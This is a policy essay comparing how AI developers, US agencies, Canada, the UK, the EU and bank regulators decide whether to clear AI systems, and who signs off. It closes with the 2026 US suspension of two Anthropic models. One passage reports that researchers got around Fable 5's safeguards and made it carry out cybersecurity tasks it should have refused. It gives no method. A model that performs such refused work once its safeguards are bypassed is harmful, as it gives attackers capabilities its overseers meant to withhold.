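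Suppose a missed danger is nine times as bad for the public as a false alarm (F = 1 and M = 9). The staff should then declare a crossing at any chance above 10%, so 30% is more than enough. But if a false alarm means a year's pause, it may hurt the company as much as a missed danger would. With F and M both set to 9, the company's threshold rises to 50%, so the company will report that the model hasn't crossed the line.

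There are two ways to bring the line back to 10%. One is to choose a milder response, so that the company's loss from a false alarm is 1 instead of 9. The other is to let someone who doesn't bear the loss from a pause decide. The pressure that Karnofsky describes therefore arises only when the loss is large and the person deciding bears it. Anthropic removed the large loss, but a milder response may also give less protection if the danger is real.

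The companies' actions fit this account. Anthropic activated ASL-3 and wrote the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 without proof that its models were dangerous, and OpenAI restricted its work on Astra without such proof too. In all three cases, the company judged itself and chose caution, but caution required only money, staff time or a few weeks' delay. The commitment that might have delayed Anthropic by years did not last long enough to show whether the company would honour it.

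None of these cases had an independent judge, so they can't show what one would have done. Some of the best evidence comes from outside AI. In Gujarat, when factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit. This suggests that Anthropic could have reduced the pressure and kept pass-or-fail clearance by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a line. Those outsiders would also have needed full access to its test records.

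An independent judge would not have solved the problem of competitors who carry on unless all of them were subject to the same judge, or at least the same rules. Anthropic similarly thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. In September 2026 CBS News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and submit its models to external evaluation, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea, though both companies still make their own decisions.

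### When outsiders must review a risk report

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Afterwards they send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to help keep the company to its public mission.

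The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors' models already cause. An extra check is sensible here because almost any developer can make this argument as long as the others keep going.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
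| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | A committee of the board | The board and the Trust |
| When outsiders take part | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and testers are available | When the policy requires it or the Trust asks, and often informally |

Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out that much.

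The first condition is very demanding. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. The ability to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself make an outside review necessary.

Anthropic also decides whether a model meets this condition, and it has revised the definition twice since version 3.0. Under the July revision, a model doesn't qualify if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says this is because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which is harder to define than it expected. Crossing the line now burdens the company much less than a pause would, so it has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed it.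 However, Anthropic still controls the definition that triggers a review of the company.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust also receives regular briefings. The policy doesn't give it a veto over ordinary releases.

Reviewers must be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities and have good reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic gives teams that depend "entirely" on it and similar companies as an example of whom to avoid. A firm that gets 90% of its income from AI developers could still qualify under that wording.

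Anthropic may withhold information from the reviewers only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. The reviewers assess the reasoning and the gaps in the public version. They can publish their disagreements and complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

But the outside reviews come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision, so the reviewers can't stop a release, though they can embarrass the company. Risk Reports also don't accompany each new model, so a model released just after one report may wait up to six months for the next. Anthropic wants outside reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may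 require this later.

When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic had tried only a partial outside review, which covered one of its four main threats. A review of its first full Risk Report was under way. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, while government agencies are reluctant to comment publicly on a single company. He would have preferred to require outside review somewhat earlier. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create suitable review organisations by committing to work with them.

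Even a late review could influence the next decision. Anthropic could show whether it did by listing in each Risk Report which of the last review's recommendations it adopted, which it rejected and why.

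## How do governments clear AI systems, and who signs?

Governments can take the clearance decision away from the organisation that wants the system, but they rarely do. They deal with clearance as users of AI, when an agency wants a system for its own work, and as regulators, when a company wants to sell or release one.

### Security authorization in US agencies

An official must authorize any information system before a US federal agency can run it. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, three people share the work, in roles similar to those in the benefits example. The system owner buys or builds the system and runs it. An assessor tests its security and privacy controls, and for all but the least sensitive systems, the assessor must have no stake in building or running it. An authorizing official, always a senior government employee, then grants or denies permission.

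The process uses a graded rating to prepare for a pass-or-fail decision. Staff rate the potential damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and the worst of the three ratings determines which controls the system needs. Permission normally comes with conditions and an end date, although an agency that monitors a system continuously can replace the date with regular reviews. Known weaknesses go into a plan with a date for each repair.

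The official may approve a system whatever its score. She decides how much risk is acceptable, and she typically controls the system's budget or runs the work it supports. So the person who signs often isn't independent of the owner, even though the assessor is. At the benefits agency, she might be the director's boss, who also wants a shorter queue. Governments arrange it this way because someone has to weigh a security risk against the harm of leaving the work undone, and a security specialist knows little about that harm.

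The authorization covers only security and privacy. A system could keep out every hacker and still stop the wrong payments.

### A checklist without a pass line

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI itself. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The benefits system would count, because it affects access to government services.

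For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must offer affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment. It must safely stop any use that doesn't comply.

This is an all-must-pass rule, but it mostly concerns procedures. The memo requires testing but sets no maximum failure rate. An agency whose tests showed that its system wrongly stopped 3% of payments would have met the testing requirement, but someone would still have to decide whether 3% was acceptable.

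The person who accepts the risk signs the impact assessment. Before that, a reviewer from the same agency who didn't help develop the system looks for gaps. The signer must receive the reviewer's comments, but the reviewer can't refuse clearance. OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and it doesn't bar the system's owner from signing. The director of benefits could commission the system, read the objections and sign anyway, as she could with a board that only advised her.

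The agency's chief AI officer can grant two kinds of exception. She can exempt a pilot from the requirements if it is limited in scale and duration, though the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt out when possible. She can also waive a requirement for a particular system if she concludes in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She can't delegate the waiver decision, and she must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

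These are sensible conditions, but the same official must also promote AI across the agency. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". She has less of a stake in any one system than the director, who has spent a year building it. But if her superiors judge her by how much AI the agency uses, every refusal counts against her.

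### Few waivers and many other exits

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop. Few seem to have used waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that most didn't mention waivers in their published lists of AI uses. The Department of Energy, one of the few agencies with a waiver in force, had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool probably didn't need a waiver.

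No government-wide total of waivers seems to be public, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to provide information about them. There is no count of extensions because M-25-21 has no extension clause.

The policy it replaced did allow extensions, and agencies used them heavily. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety by mid-December 2024, and that 206 had received extensions of up to a year. Independent evaluation was among the requirements that agencies most often needed more time for. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory, which would lower the share with extensions from about 90% to about 60%. Either way, most of these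 systems kept running after the first deadline without all the required safeguards.

The small number of waivers in 2026 is weak evidence that agencies had caught up. The 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact uses, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards. NASA, which had a single high-impact use, assured reporters that it had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Some agencies had made progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every risk field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short.

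Agencies also had easier ways to avoid the requirements than getting a waiver. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them.

The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, reported three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had already published. It also reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that reads licence plates back to "pilot", a status exempt from the minimum requirements, although the tool had been in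 operation since September 2025.

Some of these changes were probably right. An office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights, and the policy requires agencies to stop using systems they can't make safe. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five for how likely they were to abscond. The department also moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact.

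Still, the incentives favour a downgrade. A waiver leaves a public record that a high-impact system lacks a safeguard, and the chief AI officer has to renew it every year. A downgrade needs only one written determination, after which the requirements no longer apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". Agencies are also supposed to publish a summary of each determination, but the border agency's missing explanation shows that little happens if they don't.

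Much depends on whether an agency considers the AI's output the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In over half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a rebuilt version of the 2025 data, contains 110 systems that agencies decided were not high-impact, although they fall into a category presumed to be. According to Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps to evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact.

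Suppose the benefits system only recommends stopping a payment, and a caseworker must approve it. If caseworkers approve 99 of every 100 recommendations after a few seconds' glance, the recommendation is in practice the principal basis for the decision. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency could plant wrong recommendations in the queue to see whether caseworkers catch them. Downgrading a use from high-impact can remove the need for any review, so the official who approves the downgrade should not be the one who wants to use the system.

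### Waiving a prohibition

Homeland Security's revised AI directive has since given the department's chief AI officer a much wider power to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its outright prohibitions. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that experts were alarmed.

One of those prohibitions covers systems like the one in the benefits example. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that the department may not rely solely on AI outputs to arrest people, search them or deny them government benefits. To make an exception, the chief AI officer must consult other officials and document the technical and operational reasons. She can't override the law or government-wide policy, so OMB's minimum requirements still apply. The same section of the directive authorizes her to approve uses of AI and order the retirement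 of those that break the rules.

A prohibition saves officials from arguing about benefits and drawbacks each time someone wants an exception. That advantage disappears once a single official can lift the prohibition, though her power to do so may do little harm if she rarely uses it. Requiring a second signature from outside the AI office would preserve some of the advantage.

### A score that chooses the approver

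Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, makes better use of a graded score. Before a federal department automates all or part of a decision about someone, it completes an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The questions cover the kind of decision, the people it affects, the data and how easily the department can reverse a mistake. The answers produce a percentage, which places the system in one of four levels:

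| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who makes the final decision in each case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

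The score determines how much scrutiny a system gets and how senior its approver must be. At Level III, the approver is the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, who ranks above the system's owner but works in the same organisation. Approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, takes the decision out of the department. If the benefits system reached Level III, it could not stop payments by itself.

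The weak point is that the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire. It also earns points for safeguards such as consultation and data checks, and if it gets at least 80% of the available points, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system with a raw score of 58% would then drop below 50%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve it. This offsetting rule can remove the two strongest protections because the department prepared well, even if the system automates decisions that are hard to reverse.

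Departments must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can challenge an answer that looks too generous. They must also publish the expert review or a plain-language summary of it. The experts can come from universities, other public bodies, non-profit groups or a contractor the department hires. The experts advise but can't block a system. The directive doesn't cover national security systems.

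### From pass or fail to red, amber and green

In Britain, a panel of specialists from outside the service's team reviews new government digital services at set stages of development against a published Service Standard. The standard includes whether the team understands its users, whether everyone can use the service and whether it is secure. It applies to online services in general, with or without AI. The central digital office arranges the reviews of large services, generally those with over 100,000 transactions a year, and departments review their smaller ones.

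Panels used to rate each service "met" or "not met". In the early 2020s they switched to red, amber and green. A green service can go on to the next stage, and a red one has to come back for another review. An amber service can go on while its team fixes the faults, normally within three months.

Amber is a conditional clearance. It suits a service with a fault too minor to hold up everything else, such as one confusing page that a team can fix in a week. It also lets a panel avoid an unpleasant refusal. Under "met or not met", a panel that found a moderate fault had to decide whether it was serious enough to stop the service. Now the panel can choose amber. Nobody seems to have compared the two periods to see whether this has weakened the standard, which depends on how many teams with amber ratings fix the faults on time and how many of their services would have failed before.

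For the benefits system, an amber rating would be reasonable for a badly worded help page but not for a failure to send letters about stopped payments, because some recipients would lose their rent money during the three months. The scheme would be safer if it listed in advance which faults must be rated red.

### The maker's own declaration

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements before it can be sold or put into use. These include risk management, good data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The result is pass-or-fail, because a system without a declaration of conformity can't legally go on the market.

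For most high-risk uses, the company that makes the system, which the Act calls the provider, checks it and signs the declaration itself. These uses include hiring, credit, education and public benefits, so the benefits system would need a declaration too. If the agency had built the system, it would be the provider and would clear its own work.

An outside assessor takes part in two main cases. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device goes through the product's existing checks, which often involve a notified body, a government-designated testing organisation that must be independent of the provider. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider that fully follows official EU standards can either check the system itself or hire a notified body. Without such standards, it must use a notified body. If police or immigration authorities will use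 the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Certificates last four or five years at most, and a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment.

Self-assessment has more force in Europe than under an AI company's voluntary framework, because a regulator can later inspect the file, order the system off the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. In the earlier arithmetic, a fine increases the provider's share of the harm and brings its pass line closer to the right one. This depends on someone discovering the fault, and it works less well for public bodies because each member state decides how far they can be fined.

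A provider is exempt from the high-risk rules if its system does only a narrow preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider makes that judgement first, which creates the same temptation to understate the system's role as the "principal basis" test does in Washington. Market surveillance authorities can let a system run for a limited time without a completed assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life.

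Nobody can yet judge how this works in practice. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Bank models and "effective challenge"

US banks have long had guidance on checking the statistical models they use to price loans and measure risk. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, to replace a 2011 version. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

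Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to get changes made. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show why influence matters. The bank's independent reviewers found real faults in its new risk model, but the bank approved the model anyway. By then, the 2011 guidance, which already called for effective challenge, had been in place for nine months.

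SR 26-2 treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. The JPMorgan case partly supports this. However, outsiders can check a reporting line quickly, but they have to read the reviews to judge their rigour. A bank that wants lenient reviewers can therefore claim rigour more easily than it can hide that they report to the traders.

Review normally comes before a model's first use. In an urgent case, a bank may use the model before review if it considers the limitations, informs the people affected by them and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank makes all these decisions itself. SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

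In a footnote, the guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to decide what controls these tools need. The guidance's page of advice about independent challenge therefore applies to a simple statistical model for approving loans, but not to a language model that does the same job.

### Washington withdraws two models

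The frontier models that AI companies release to the public were outside all these arrangements until 2026, when the US government began to influence releases directly. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing or permit requirement.

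Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those who work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

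The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that officials had first spent hours begging the company to cooperate.

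Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model became public the next day. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps together are in effect a licensing system, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its products is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

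The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Only participating companies may see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, writes that the framework excludes models that anyone can download and modify. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

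The government is much more independent of the owner than OpenAI's leadership or a chief AI officer is, but that doesn't make it impartial. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that, given this history, it is hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Without published evidence or criteria, neither the government nor its critics can show what the motive was.

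It is equally hard to judge whether the withdrawal was a mistake. If other models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days disrupted many people's work while protecting few. If the bypass exposed abilities that other models lacked, a fast shutdown may have been right, since a slower public process could have left the model available to attackers. The government's classified evidence might settle this, but the public has only the accounts of Anthropic and its supporters.

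De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers security review before release reasonable in principle and asks for published thresholds and time limits. She points to older export rules, which published the encryption strengths and processor speeds that required a licence while the government kept its assessment methods secret. AI developers could similarly know in advance which abilities trigger a review without seeing the test questions. Companies would have an incentive to stay just below a public threshold, much as Gujarat's auditors reported smoke readings just below the limit, but secret test questions would make that harder.

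The legal basis is also weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that export law is a strained fit for the order. The Atlantic Council notes that export controls normally target particular uses, such as building a weapon, instead of taking a whole service offline. The Council wants Congress to create a clear process, since a later administration could undo anything that rests on executive orders.

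### What release approval would need

Before the June order, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a site on national security law. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell had examined that idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The paper defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments that a product must go through, combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

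By that definition, the United States had half of such a system in the summer of 2026. The government could keep a model from the public, but companies had no published set of experiments specifying what they had to show. The FDA also leaves most of the testing to the company, but it says what kind of trial it expects, gives reasons when it refuses and works to target dates.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug approval would transfer easily to frontier AI, for four reasons, and events since then illustrate most of them.

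- A regulator has to define the product. A drug is the same molecule after approval, but Fable 5 became a different risk when someone found a way around its safeguards, although Anthropic hadn't changed it.
- The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. A drug trial counts deaths and recoveries among patients, and there is no similar record for AI catastrophes.
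- The risks can spread from one place to another. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and the voluntary framework leaves those models out.
- Many parties share the work. One company trains a model, another adds tools and a third puts it in front of the public, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval or answer for the result.

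These problems don't rule out approval in the long run, but Carpenter and Ezell expect that governments will first have to learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests. The classified benchmark could be a start. Just Security considers it a solid basis for mandatory review, but regrets that the order doesn't make it binding. However, the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, and outside researchers can't check a secret test for blind spots. Independent experts with security clearance could at least review the method and publish their opinion of whether it is sound.

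The benefits system avoids some of these difficulties because the agency knows what the system is for, can count the payments it wrongly stops and can switch it off. A government that wants practice in approving AI could therefore begin with its own high-impact systems and give a body outside each agency the power to refuse them. None of the three governments described here gives an outside body that power as a general rule.

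### The arrangements side by side

| | Form of decision | Who decides | Distance from the owner | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security authorization | Permission or denial, with conditions and usually an end date | Authorizing official | Often responsible for the same budget or work; the assessor is independent | Known weaknesses allowed under a repair plan |
| US federal AI policy | Required procedures, then a signed acceptance of risk | Agency official | Can be the owner; a separate reviewer comments | Pilots, waivers, downgrades |
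| Canada | A score sets one of four levels of scrutiny | Department; deputy head at Level III; Treasury Board at Level IV | Grows with the level | National security systems |
| UK service assessments | Red, amber or green | Panel of specialists | Outside the team, sometimes in the same department | Amber services continue during repairs |
| EU AI Act | Declaration of conformity, required for sale or use | Usually the provider; a notified body in some cases | None, or a separate organisation | Narrow tasks; emergencies |
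| US bank models | Internal review, with no binding rule | The bank | Enough to stay objective | Urgent use; generative AI and agents |
| US frontier models | Voluntary review, backed by the threat of export controls | Federal officials | Outside the company, but not clearly impartial | Downloadable models |
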